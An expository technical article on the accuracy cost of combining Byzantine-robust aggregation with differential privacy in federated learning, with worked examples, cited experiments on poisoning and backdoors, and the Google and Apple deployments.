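# Combining robust aggregation with differential privacy: the effect on model accuracy

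## What the two defences do and why they affect each other

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any of them sharing it. Hospitals can train a shared diagnostic model this way, and banks can train a fraud detector. Each party, or worker, uses its own records to compute an update, and sends only that update to a central server. The update is a long list of numbers that describes how the model should change. The server combines the updates and sends back the new model.

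Workers in this scheme can send dishonest updates, and every update carries traces of the records behind it. Robust aggregation addresses the first problem by combining updates with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad ones can pull the result. Differential privacy (DP) addresses the second by adding random noise to hide each record's influence. The two conflict because robust aggregation relies on honest updates lying close together, and privacy noise scatters them. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues made what they believe was the first theoretical study of the combination, and concluded that the standard techniques work poorly together in models with many parameters. Newer methods carry guarantees for both robustness and privacy, though *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker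 Assumptions* (2026) still describes most of the literature as relying on strong assumptions.

### One round of training

A model is a list of d adjustable numbers, its parameters, and d can run into the billions. Training lowers the loss, a score of how badly the model does on the data. In the standard version, which Guerraoui and colleagues set out, one round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters, w, to all n workers.
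2. Each worker draws a batch of b records from the m it holds. For each record it computes the gradient, a list of d slopes showing how the loss changes with each parameter, and it averages these over the batch.
3. Each worker sends its averaged gradient g to the server as its update.
4. The server combines the n updates into one vector G, normally by averaging, and sets the new parameters to w − γG, where the learning rate γ controls the size of the step.

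The cycle repeats for T rounds. In a common variant, workers reduce communication by taking several steps on their own data before sending the resulting change in the parameters.

Averaging works well when every worker is honest. Each worker's gradient is a rough estimate because it is computed from a small batch, but the errors of different workers partly cancel, so the error in the average falls as one over the square root of n.

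### Poisoning and leakage

A malicious worker may send anything. Researchers call such a worker "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper on generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The term also covers non-malicious machines with faulty software. Security analyses assume the worst case, in which the malicious workers know the algorithm, see what the others send and act together.

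Malicious workers carry out data poisoning when they corrupt training records but otherwise follow the protocol. In model poisoning they forge the update itself, which gives them far more freedom. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts the attacks by aim. Availability attacks reduce the accuracy of the whole model and usually require control of a large share of the workers. Targeted attacks change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks plant a trigger that makes the model misclassify any input containing it. NIST also calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. The cases it documents, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and attempts on Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them, and none was a federated system.

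Privacy attacks work in the opposite direction, using the update to learn about the data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, membership reveals a diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the records themselves. Guerraoui and colleagues cite one such attack, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2019, as a reason to distrust the server. It starts from a random fake image, computes the gradient that image would produce, and alters the image until its gradient matches the one the worker sent. It recovered training images along with their labels. Because the server receives the workers' gradients, it can carry out this attack itself. Most analyses therefore assume an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives.

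### Why one worker can move an average anywhere

Suppose 100 workers each send a number to a server, which averages them. If the 99 honest numbers add up to 12, a malicious worker can make the average 5,000 by sending 499,988. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious worker can make any weighted average in which every weight is non-zero equal any vector. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing the other updates, but a rough estimate of them works nearly as well.

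The median is much harder to move. The server sorts the 100 numbers and takes the middle, so 499,988 counts as one value on the high side, just as 13 would. As long as fewer than half the workers are malicious (n > 2f, where f is the number of malicious workers), the median lies between values that honest workers sent. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the average. The server sorts the values, discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies both methods to whole updates one coordinate at a time, so the first number of the result is the median or trimmed mean of all the first numbers, and so on through all d.

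Yin and colleagues point out that resisting attack is not enough, since a server that always output zero would resist every attack and learn nothing. They show that the error of a good rule has a random part, which shrinks as more workers join, and a part caused by malicious workers, which is proportional to their share.

The median is also less accurate than the average when nobody attacks. On bell-shaped data its random error is about 25% larger, and on lopsided data it doesn't estimate the mean at all. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy*, give the example of a census of incomes, where a few very high earners lift the mean well above the median. Using the median to estimate the mean would then give too low a figure, however many people reply.

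### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure M, here the whole computation that turns a worker's records into what it sends. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Whoever sees the output can then learn very little about whether that one record was there. With ε = 0.1, the record can make any output at most about 11% more likely; with ε = 1, it can make an output up to about 2.7 times as likely. δ is a small allowance for failure, often set to 0.00001. If each worker is one person, designers may want the stronger version, in which D and D′ differ in all of one worker's data.

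*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition of differential privacy as a limit on membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a record was in the data. The attacker can make two kinds of mistake, false alarms and misses, and (ε, δ)-DP prevents both from being rare. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most about 14% of the records that were in the data.

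To achieve this, a worker first needs a ceiling on what one record can do. Clipping supplies it. If a record's gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the worker multiplies it by C/‖g‖, which keeps its direction and shrinks its length to C; shorter gradients stay as they are. After the worker averages over a batch of b, swapping one record can move the result by at most 2C/b. This ceiling is the sensitivity. The Gaussian mechanism then adds to every coordinate an independent bell-shaped random number with standard deviation

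s = (2C/b) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

a formula that holds for ε below 1. With C = 1, a batch of 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s comes to about 0.19. That sounds mild until one counts coordinates. In a model with a million parameters the noise vector has a length of about 194, while clipping has held the gradient beneath it to a length of at most 1. Training can survive this because noise from different workers and different rounds cancels, whereas the gradient keeps pointing roughly the same way.

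Each round reveals more, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest rule adds the budgets of all the rounds, so 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 each give a total of 10, which protects little. A tighter theorem takes into account that the losses of different rounds partly offset each other. For the same 1,000 rounds it gives a total of about 1.6, but adds 0.00001 to δ. Practical systems use software accountants that give even tighter estimates. Even then, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds while keeping the same total budget requires about 40% more noise in each.

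### A hundred workers with one number each

In a simple example that combines the two defences, 100 workers each send one number to a server, which estimates the true mean by taking the median. The true mean is 0. Ten workers are malicious, and the 90 honest numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The ten attackers do the most damage when all their values fall on the same side, say the high one. The median of the sorted list lies between the 50th and 51st values. With ten false values at the top, these are the 50th and 51st of the 90 honest values, whose own median lies between the 45th and 46th. Fifty out of 90 is 55.6%, and the point on a bell curve with 55.6% of the values below it lies 0.14 standard deviations above the centre. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) gives the general formula for this largest shift,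 Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − f/n))), where f/n is the malicious share and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a position on it. The shift is 0.32 at 20% malicious and 0.97 at 40%. Without privacy, the ten attackers achieve very little, because they move the estimate by only 0.14 when a typical honest number is already off by 1.

Next, each worker protects its number by adding noise of standard deviation 10 before sending it. The standard deviation of the numbers the honest workers send rises from 1 to √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. The push is still 0.14 standard deviations, but that is now about 1.4. The combined estimate from 100 workers can therefore be off by more than one honest worker's number typically was before the noise.

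The attackers also don't need to send conspicuous values to do this. If all ten send 5, their values are half a standard deviation from the truth, and about 28 of the 90 honest workers have sent something larger. Inspecting individual reports would not identify the ten attackers, and the median would still be about 1.4.

One would hope that more workers would help, since they help so much with noise in general. They do help with the random errors.

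| Workers (10% malicious in the median columns) | Random error of the plain average, everyone honest | Random error of the median | Malicious push on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1.4 |

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the same split as a formula, in which the squared error of the median is of the order σ²(1/n + (f/n)²), where σ is the spread of the honest reports. Recruiting more participants reduces only the 1/n part, while σ², which includes the privacy noise, multiplies both parts. The median averages out the noise almost as well as the mean does, as the third column shows, so Allouah and colleagues are slightly imprecise when they write that it does not attenuate individual noise as averaging does. The error that remains is the shift caused by the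 dishonest reports, and the size of that shift depends on the noise.

The median has the smallest worst-case push of any rule whose answer shifts by the same amount when all the inputs shift, a 1964 result of Peter Huber's that Adrover and Ruiz recall. In this example, a trimmed mean that drops ten values at each end does somewhat worse, at 0.21 standard deviations, because the server throws out the ten lowest honest values along with the ten false ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why no rule can remove the push entirely. If two bell curves have centres close enough together, attackers can add false values to each so that the mixtures become identical. Even with unlimited data from that mixture, a server could not tell which centre was the true one. The wider the curves, the further apart the centres can be.

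### From one number to d parameters

Malicious workers can shift a coordinate-wise median slightly in each of an update's d coordinates, and these small errors combine into a larger one. Diakonikolas and Kane find that the length of the combined error can reach the order of (f/n)·√d for honest data with spread 1. They find the same growth for the geometric median, the point with the smallest summed distance to all the updates.

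Privacy noise makes this worse because clipping fixes the length of the whole gradient. The more parameters there are, the less signal each one carries, while the noise per coordinate stays the same. In the earlier case of a million parameters, with noise of 0.19 per coordinate, 10% malicious workers can shift each coordinate of the median by about 0.027. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a million coordinates has 0.001 in each. The shift can thus be 27 times as long as the gradient the server is trying to estimate, and it can point the same way in every round, so later rounds do not cancel it. This is why Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that, under the usual guarantees, either the batch must grow with √d or the tolerable share of malicious workers must shrink as √d grows.

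Workers' data also differ naturally, since one hospital sees more children and another more cancer. This heterogeneity already makes malicious workers harder to detect, because an honest worker with unusual records looks much like a careful attacker. Allouah and colleagues describe privacy noise as artificial heterogeneity added to the natural kind. The noise makes the updates differ more only if it is added before the server combines them. *Giskard* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by adding the noise afterwards, inside a cryptographic computation.

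Adding noise after the combining step raises a different problem, because one worker can change the output of a robust rule much more than it changes an average. Suppose 51 of 101 workers send −1 and 50 send +1, so the median is −1. If one worker changes from −1 to +1, the median jumps to +1, while the average moves by about 0.02. A guarantee that hides any one worker's participation has to cover that jump, so the median needs about a hundred times as much noise as the average. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) states more generally that robust rules often have high sensitivity, and that simply adding DP noise to their output does not ensure that training converges to a good model.

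### Measuring the loss in accuracy

Experiments report the damage as accuracy, the share of held-out test examples that the trained model classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is measured when all workers were honest during training, and accuracy under attack when f of them carried out a stated attack. Neither follows directly from the errors computed above, which concern a single estimate in a single round. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the harm that noise does to training error as intuitive, but its effect on the gap between error on training data and error on new data as less clear.

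To separate the two defences, an experimenter trains four times under the same conditions: with neither defence (accuracy A₀), with DP alone (A_P), with robust aggregation alone (A_R) and with both (A_B). The interaction cost is the accuracy lost by using both, beyond the sum of what each loses alone:

(A₀ − A_B) − (A₀ − A_P) − (A₀ − A_R) = A_P + A_R − A₀ − A_B.

If the interaction cost is zero, the accuracy loss from using both defences is the sum of their separate losses. Under attack, robust aggregation alone usually raises accuracy, so its own loss is negative, and the interaction cost then measures how much of that gain the privacy noise removes.

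Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, ran all four on a synthetic task resembling fraud detection. Five of the 20 workers reversed their updates and doubled them. The robust rule was a trimmed mean, and workers added noise to their updates before sending them.

| Training run | Accuracy | F1 score on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.841 | 0.722 |
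| Attack, no defence | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Attack, DP alone | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean alone | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Attack, both | 0.651 | 0.119 |

The noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points without the trimmed mean and by 11.6 points with it, an interaction effect of 10.2 points. With both defences on, the model was less accurate than with neither. Accuracy is hard to interpret here, though, because about 70% of the examples belong to one class. A model that always guessed that class would score about 0.70, and three of the four attacked runs fall below this. The F1 score, which combines the share of rarer cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, is more informative. On F1, the two defences together still do better than no defence, but they lose most of the trimmed mean's gain.

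The privacy in this experiment was also weaker than its total ε of about 9 suggests. Nayak's approximate formula gives that figure only by treating each worker as if it took part in one round out of 20, but in the algorithm all 20 workers send an update in every round. The updates would reveal far more to a server that keeps them all than that ε allows, and hiding the workers properly would take much more noise than the amount that lowered accuracy by 11.6 points.

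## Deciding who is trusted and where the noise is added

In Nayak's experiment, each worker added noise to its update before sending it, which suits workers who do not trust the server. If they trusted it, the server could add noise once, after combining the updates, and achieve the same ε with much less noise. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe the standard dilemma as either adding excessive noise on every device or assuming that the service provider is honest. So anyone building a federated system has to decide early whether the server may receive exact updates, only noisy ones, or none at all. This decision determines how much noise reaches the model and what information a robust aggregation rule can use.

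### Exact, noisy or hidden updates

Under central DP, workers send exact updates, and the server combines them and adds noise to the result. The guarantee holds against anyone who receives only the models, such as the other workers and later users, but not against the server or anyone who breaks into it. Under local DP, workers add noise to their updates before sending them, so the guarantee also holds against the server.

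Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. This alone does not provide differential privacy, because an exact sum can still reveal a record. In distributed DP, each worker therefore adds a little noise to its update before secure aggregation. One worker's noise is too small to hide its own update, but the combined noise is enough to make the sum differentially private.

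Some operators now replace the trusted server with a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

In the table, s is the standard deviation of the noise that would hide one update by itself.

| Setting | Whom the guarantee protects against | What a robust rule receives | Noise in the plain average of n updates |
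|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | Anyone who receives only the models, but not the server | Exact updates | s/n |
| Local DP | Everyone, including the server | Noisy updates | s/√n |
| Secure aggregation alone | No DP guarantee, though the server cannot read single updates | Only the sum | None |
| Secure aggregation with noise shares | Everyone, including an honest-but-curious server, if the cryptography holds and enough workers add their share | Only the sum | s/n |
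| Central DP inside an enclave | Everyone, including the server's operator, if the hardware holds | Exact updates, inside the enclave | s/n |

Let n be the number of workers and s the standard deviation of the noise needed to protect one worker's update on its own. With central DP, the noise in the average has standard deviation s/n, because a worker's influence on the average is only 1/n of its influence on its own update. With local DP, each worker adds noise with standard deviation s, and these independent noises partly cancel in the average, leaving s/√n. With noise shares, each worker adds noise with standard deviation s/√n, so the noise has standard deviation s in the sum and s/n in the average, the same as with central DP.

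For an update of length at most 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives a noise standard deviation s of about 19.4 when the noise must hide all of a worker's data. With 100 workers, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1.94 per coordinate under local DP and 0.19 under central DP. Local DP needs 10,000 workers to reach 0.19.

The difference between central and local DP is just as visible in a trained model's accuracy. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, trained a digit classifier with 100 workers at an ε of about 27. Without any attack, ordinary training reached 83% accuracy under central DP but only about 30% under local DP.

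The table's figure for central noise assumes a plain average. One worker can shift a median much further than an average, as in the example with 101 workers, so a server that adds noise after a median must add more of it and loses much of the advantage of central noise.

If 10 of 100 workers leave out their noise shares, the total noise drops by only about 5%, and the others can make up for that by adding slightly more. Fake workers are a more serious problem. If the server invents 99 of the 100 workers, it can subtract what they sent, leaving one real update hidden by a noise share of 1.94 instead of the necessary 19.4. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), who build these systems at Google, call a scalable defence against such injected messages an open problem.

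### Hiding one record or one worker

A hospital that takes part in training holds thousands of records, each about one patient, so hiding one record comes close to hiding one person. All the records on a phone belong to the same person, who may have typed ten thousand sentences. Hiding one of those sentences does little for that person, so the guarantee has to cover everything on the phone. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this broader guarantee a natural fit for phones, since each person's data is already on a separate device.

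At the same ε, hiding a whole worker takes far more noise than hiding one record. With a batch of 100 and the settings above, hiding one record takes noise of 0.19 per coordinate, as computed earlier. Hiding the whole worker takes 19.4, because changing the worker's dataset can move the batch average a hundred times as far as changing one record. Over a full training run, the gap depends on m, the number of records per worker. For strongly convex problems under local DP, Allouah and colleagues (2023) give an extra training loss of order d/(ε²nm²) when the guarantee covers one record. Their 2025 paper gives d/(ε²n) when it covers a worker. With 1,000 records per worker and the same ε, the extra loss is a million times larger when the guarantee covers a worker, ignoring constants.

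A record-level guarantee extends to several records, but it weakens quickly. If ε is 0.5 for one record, the general bound for a patient with five records is 2.5, which allows an output to become about 12 times as likely. For a patient with 20 records, the bound on δ exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

Comparing published values of ε is therefore risky even within one paper. Allouah and colleagues (2025) use worker-level ε of 26.4 to 39.6 in some experiments and record-level ε of 13.7 in others, but the smaller value covers only a single image. The period covered also matters. A copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* archived in 2022 gives ε = 4 for one Safari feature and limits each user to two contributions a day. If each contribution uses the full 4, simple addition gives 8 for a day and 240 for a 30-day month.

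### Bad data or arbitrary updates

Each worker clips its update and adds local noise on its own machine. A worker that only has corrupted records still runs the standard software, so its update is clipped to a length of at most the threshold C and gets as much noise as any other worker's. An attacker who controls a worker's software can skip both steps. Skipping the noise helps the attacker, who can then send exactly the update that does the most damage, while the noise spreads out the honest updates.

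A server that receives exact updates can clip them again to limit a malicious worker's influence. Under local DP, the server's length limit has to allow for the noise that workers add. With a million parameters and noise with standard deviation 19.4 per coordinate, an honest update has a length of about 19,400, although the gradient inside it has a length of at most 1. A malicious worker can therefore send a vector of the same length that points entirely in one chosen direction and still pass a length check.

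Allouah and colleagues (2023) consider data corruption the weaker of the two threats, but very realistic and common in practice. Designers can partly choose which threat they face. Intel's OpenFL system runs enclaves on the workers' machines, so the server can check which code produced an update before accepting it. Alternatively, workers can upload encrypted records, and an enclave elsewhere can compute the gradients. A malicious worker can then lie about its data but cannot forge a gradient. However, the records leave the device, and their secrecy depends on the enclave.

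### Why cryptography can hide a sum but not a median

In the usual form of secure aggregation, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three workers hold the values 2, 3 and 500, and the third is malicious. The first and second share the number 6,100, the first and third share −2,750, and the second and third share 3,900. The lower-numbered worker in each pair does the adding.

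- The first worker sends 2 + 6,100 − 2,750 = 3,352.
- The second sends 3 − 6,100 + 3,900 = −2,197.
- The third sends 500 + 2,750 − 3,900 = −650.

The server adds the three messages and gets the correct sum, 505. It learns nothing from any single message. The malicious worker's message is the least extreme of the three, and the median of the messages, −650, is unrelated to the real values.

In secure aggregation, the secret numbers that hide each update cancel because the server only adds. They generally don't cancel under a median, which sorts the values, or Krum, which measures distances between updates to pick the one closest to its neighbours, because these operations are non-linear. *FORTA* (2025) describes the same conflict between common filters, which compare individual updates, and privacy, which requires those updates to stay hidden. Plain secure aggregation also leaves the server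 with an average, which Blanchard and colleagues showed a single malicious worker can control.

A partial solution is to keep the sum but restrict its inputs. Systems such as ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL make each worker prove, without revealing its update, that the update is within a limit, for instance on its length. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) object in *PRoVeFL* that such checks are simple heuristics that do not compare the updates within a round. With a length limit of 1 and 10 malicious workers out of 100, the attackers can still add a vector of length 0.1 to the average every round, in any direction they choose.

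### Computing cost as a third side of the trade-off

Allouah and colleagues (2023) generalize this conflict, arguing that a designer can have only two of robustness, privacy and efficiency. They use an income census as an example. People can add noise to their incomes before reporting them, which protects privacy and takes little computing but makes the estimate less accurate. The census office can take the median, which resists false reports but, as already explained, differs from the average. The median of noisy reports has both errors. People can also encrypt their incomes with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The office can then compute an accurate average quickly, but one absurd false income still ruins it. A median computed on encrypted incomes is private and withstands false reports, but it takes a lot of computing.

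They back this with timings for nine workers:

| One aggregation step | Model size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Average, unencrypted | 1.25 million parameters | 0.00005 seconds |
| Median, unencrypted | 1.25 million parameters | 0.0002 seconds |
| Average, encrypted | 1.25 million parameters | 1.1 seconds |
| Median or trimmed mean, encrypted | 713,000 parameters | Over 2 minutes |

Over 500 rounds, the encrypted average would take about 9 minutes and the encrypted median about 17 hours. The approach that adds noise can also be slow to compute. Any method that combines local DP with robustness must lose some minimum amount of accuracy, and SMEA, the only rule the paper describes as keeping the loss to that minimum, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of malicious workers.

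A theorem sets the minimum loss from noise, but the two minutes come from one implementation, and better engineering can reduce them. Kasyap and colleagues already run Krum and the trimmed mean on encrypted updates split across several servers. They report running up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also spread trust over several servers. Their design keeps the updates private only if at least one server is honest. Encryption protects only the updates, so the finished model still needs noise to be differentially private.

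The argument also assumes the strongest opponents: a server that studies every message and malicious workers that can send anything in every round. Allouah and colleagues (2023) themselves say that all three goals become compatible against weaker opponents, though some of their exceptions are better supported than others.

Trusting the server works best because the privacy error becomes n times smaller and the server can compute the median without encryption in a fraction of a millisecond. Using two servers that do not share information with each other also helps. The paper cites a system by Hao and colleagues that trained a 270,000-parameter model with 100 workers in about 100 seconds and lost at most 3% accuracy with 20% of the workers malicious. Those servers held their own sample data to detect bad updates, which is a restriction when the data is too sensitive to hand over.

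The exception for workers that attack only occasionally is less reliable. It uses the fast encrypted average in rounds without an attack and the slow median in the others. If one round in ten needed the median, rounds would take about 13 seconds on average instead of two minutes. But the server has to know which rounds are attacked. If it averages even one of them by mistake, the attacker can change the model arbitrarily, and an attacker who can guess the schedule will wait for the averaging rounds.

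CAFCOR, a 2025 method from the same three researchers, weakens the claim. Its workers share random seeds so that most of their noise cancels. It needs neither a trusted server nor heavy cryptography, and it approaches the accuracy of central DP when few workers are malicious. The 2023 paper set enclaves aside because they need special hardware on both the server and the workers, and because researchers had found security holes in them. Google's current system needs the hardware only on the server, which weakens the first objection, but the security holes remain a fair one.

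### What Google and Apple run

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. Until recently, phones sent their updates to Google's server, which added noise to the combined result. Daly and colleagues (2024) report more than thirty language models trained this way, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee depended on Google adding the noise honestly. For another Android feature, which selects text, Google tried secure aggregation with each phone adding a share of the noise. The shares were too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so its engineers had to rely on testing whether the model had memorised planted secrets.

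*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes the replacement. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, and enclaves on Google's servers do all the training and add the noise. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists every program that may decrypt its data, and outsiders can read those programs. Because the data is already on the servers when training starts, the system can spread it evenly over the rounds. In one English model, each phone took part in at most 3 of 5,000 rounds, compared with 8 under the old system, which cut the noise needed for the same privacy budget almost in half.

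The team compared a model from the new system with the one in production, giving each to 3.5 million devices. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions stayed about the same, although the new model used a third of the privacy budget and trained in three weeks instead of two months. The budgets are compared in zCDP, a measure of privacy loss. By the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new model has an ε of roughly 4.7 and the production model roughly 8.3, so the reduction is smaller in this more familiar measure.

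Each training round used 6,500 phones. By the scaling in the first table, adding noise locally with the same privacy guarantee would have left about 80 times as much noise in the average (80 is roughly the square root of 6,500).

In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), Apple's phones train a model that picks which app should handle a spoken request, then add noise to the update and encrypt it before sending. The paper gives a privacy budget only for its simulations (ε = 2). In those simulations, a model trained without federated learning or noise reached an accuracy of 0.856. The private version reached 0.852 with 10,000 devices per round and 0.83 with 1,000, though the larger run also used ten times as much data. In a two-week live test on about 15 million devices, the new model reduced how often users were asked to clarify which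 app they meant by 15.6%. The paper attributes the gain mainly to newer training data.

Apple collects usage statistics with noise added entirely on the phone. Each phone reports whether it has seen a certain fragment of text, but sometimes sends a random answer instead. Apple can detect a term only after hundreds of people have used it. This much noise is tolerable because each phone answers one small question, whereas a model update with a million coordinates would need noise in every one.

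Google's newest statistics system, built for Android's SafetyCore service, runs its calculation inside an enclave and also uses cryptography to protect the reports. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain that each phone sends one encrypted message, and that the servers can decrypt only the total, with DP noise already in it. Google added the cryptography because researchers regularly find ways to extract information from enclaves, and it expects them to find more. Individual reports stay encrypted even inside the enclave, so the system could not sort them to find a median.

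Neither the Gboard paper nor Apple's app-selection paper describes a median, a trimmed mean or any other filter against malicious phones. Google could add one to Gboard, since the enclave runs whatever Python program Google publishes and has every phone's data in readable form. Google would then have to add more noise, because one phone has more influence on a robust rule. Attackers could read the rule in the public log, but the standard security analyses already assume that they know it.

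## Checking whether one defence is enough

Differential privacy (DP) and robust aggregation each provide part of the other's protection, mainly when the server is trusted. Gboard's privacy guarantee limits what malicious phones can do to some degree, even without a filter. If the finished model comes out almost the same whether or not one phone took part, a single malicious phone cannot have changed it much. Conversely, one can argue that a robust rule that barely reacts to a few false updates must also reveal little about any one honest update. If either defence fully provided the other's protection, a designer could use it alone and avoid the extra accuracy loss from combining them. However, when each worker adds its own noise, DP makes some attacks easier.

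### How many poisoned records a privacy budget can absorb

An attacker who poisons k records produces a dataset k steps away from the clean one, so the DP guarantee for one record applies k times in a row. Let p be the probability of some bad outcome on clean data, for instance a model that approves a certain kind of fraud. After one changed record the probability is at most e^ε·p + δ. After two it is at most e^ε(e^ε·p + δ) + δ, and after k it is at most

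e^(kε)·p + δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property, known as group privacy, also weakened the guarantee for a patient with several records. It holds for every possible attack because its derivation uses only the number of changed records. The table gives e^(kε), the largest factor by which the attacker can multiply p.

| Poisoned records (k) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 20 |
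| 3 | 1.3 | 20 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 10¹³ |
| 100 | 22,000 | 10⁴³ | 10¹³⁰ |

With ε = 1, three poisoned records can raise the probability of an outcome from 0.1% to at most 2%. With 100 poisoned records, the bound exceeds 1 and therefore rules nothing out. The δ term alone can also make the bound useless. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it reaches 0.13 at ten poisoned records and exceeds 1 at thirteen, so the bound no longer limits even outcomes that were impossible on clean data.

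Under a record-level guarantee, k counts corrupted records, and under a worker-level guarantee it counts malicious workers. A hospital that corrupts 1,000 of its records therefore adds 1,000 to k under the first and 1 under the second. Gboard's guarantees cover whole phones. For its most private model (ε = 0.994), the bound allows three malicious phones to make an outcome about 20 times as likely. For the least private one (ε = 13.69), it allows a single phone to make an outcome about 880,000 times as likely.

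Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, state the bound in terms of an average score of how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. When δ is zero and the score is never negative, poisoning k records cannot reduce the score below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. Halving the score therefore takes at least 7 records at ε = 0.1, but possibly only one at ε = 1.

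They also attacked private learners trained without federation. With ε = 0.1, changing 10 of 317 synthetic points had little effect, but the attacks grew stronger as the number rose to 100. On the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, also with ε = 0.1, they picked ten patients with abnormal spines and tried to make the model classify them as normal. The attacks pushed the average loss below the level of a model that gives each class a 50% chance. With ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records (6.3%) made the learner rate a poor wine much more highly.

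None of these attacks came close to the theorem's limit, which is 1/22,000 of the clean cost at ε = 0.1 and k = 100. Ma and colleagues suggest that either the bound is loose because it ignores how a particular learner works, or stronger attacks exist. Designers cannot tell which is true, so they cannot rely on the extra protection.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used group privacy to certify single predictions. Their setting is central DP. Let F_A be the model's confidence in its top class for some input and F_B its confidence in the runner-up, both averaged over the randomness of training. At worst, k malicious workers divide F_A by e^(kε) and multiply F_B by e^(kε). If δ is negligible, the top class therefore stays on top as long as

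k < ln(F_A/F_B) / (2ε).

With confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, this certifies the prediction against one malicious worker at ε = 1 and against 14 at ε = 0.1. But lowering ε requires more noise, which reduces the model's confidence. If the confidences at ε = 0.1 fell to 0.30 and 0.25, the formula would not certify the prediction against even one malicious worker. In experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy certified predictions best and very strong privacy did worse. Greater heterogeneity also reduced the number of malicious workers the certificate could cover. The certificate applies to the prediction averaged over many training runs, so a single released model may still give a different answer.

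### What clipping does and what noise does

The formal bound needs clipping and noise together, but experiments can vary them separately. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, planted a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits. There were 2,400 workers with 100 images each, and 24 took part in each round, including one malicious worker. The malicious worker changed one corner pixel from black to white in its images and labelled them all as 0. Training ran for 300 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

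| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping to length 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Clipping to length 5, plus light noise | about 90% | 16% |
| Clipping to length 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) | 10% |

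Clipping provides most of the protection here, because this kind of backdoor relies on the attacker multiplying its update so that it survives averaging with 23 honest ones. Clipping shrinks the update again, and if its length is at most 3, it can move the average of 24 by at most 0.125 in a round.

At the same clipping length of 5, adding light noise cut the backdoor's success rate from 37% to 16%. That noise gives no meaningful privacy, because its scale doesn't account for the privacy loss that accumulates over 300 rounds. So noise can weaken a backdoor at levels far too low to protect a worker's privacy. Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP defends better than the simpler methods, but their main comparison uses clipping at 5. Clipping at 3 defended about as well as central DP at ε = 3 and kept about 12 points more accuracy. DP's extra accuracy loss therefore brings little benefit to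 someone who cares only about this backdoor.

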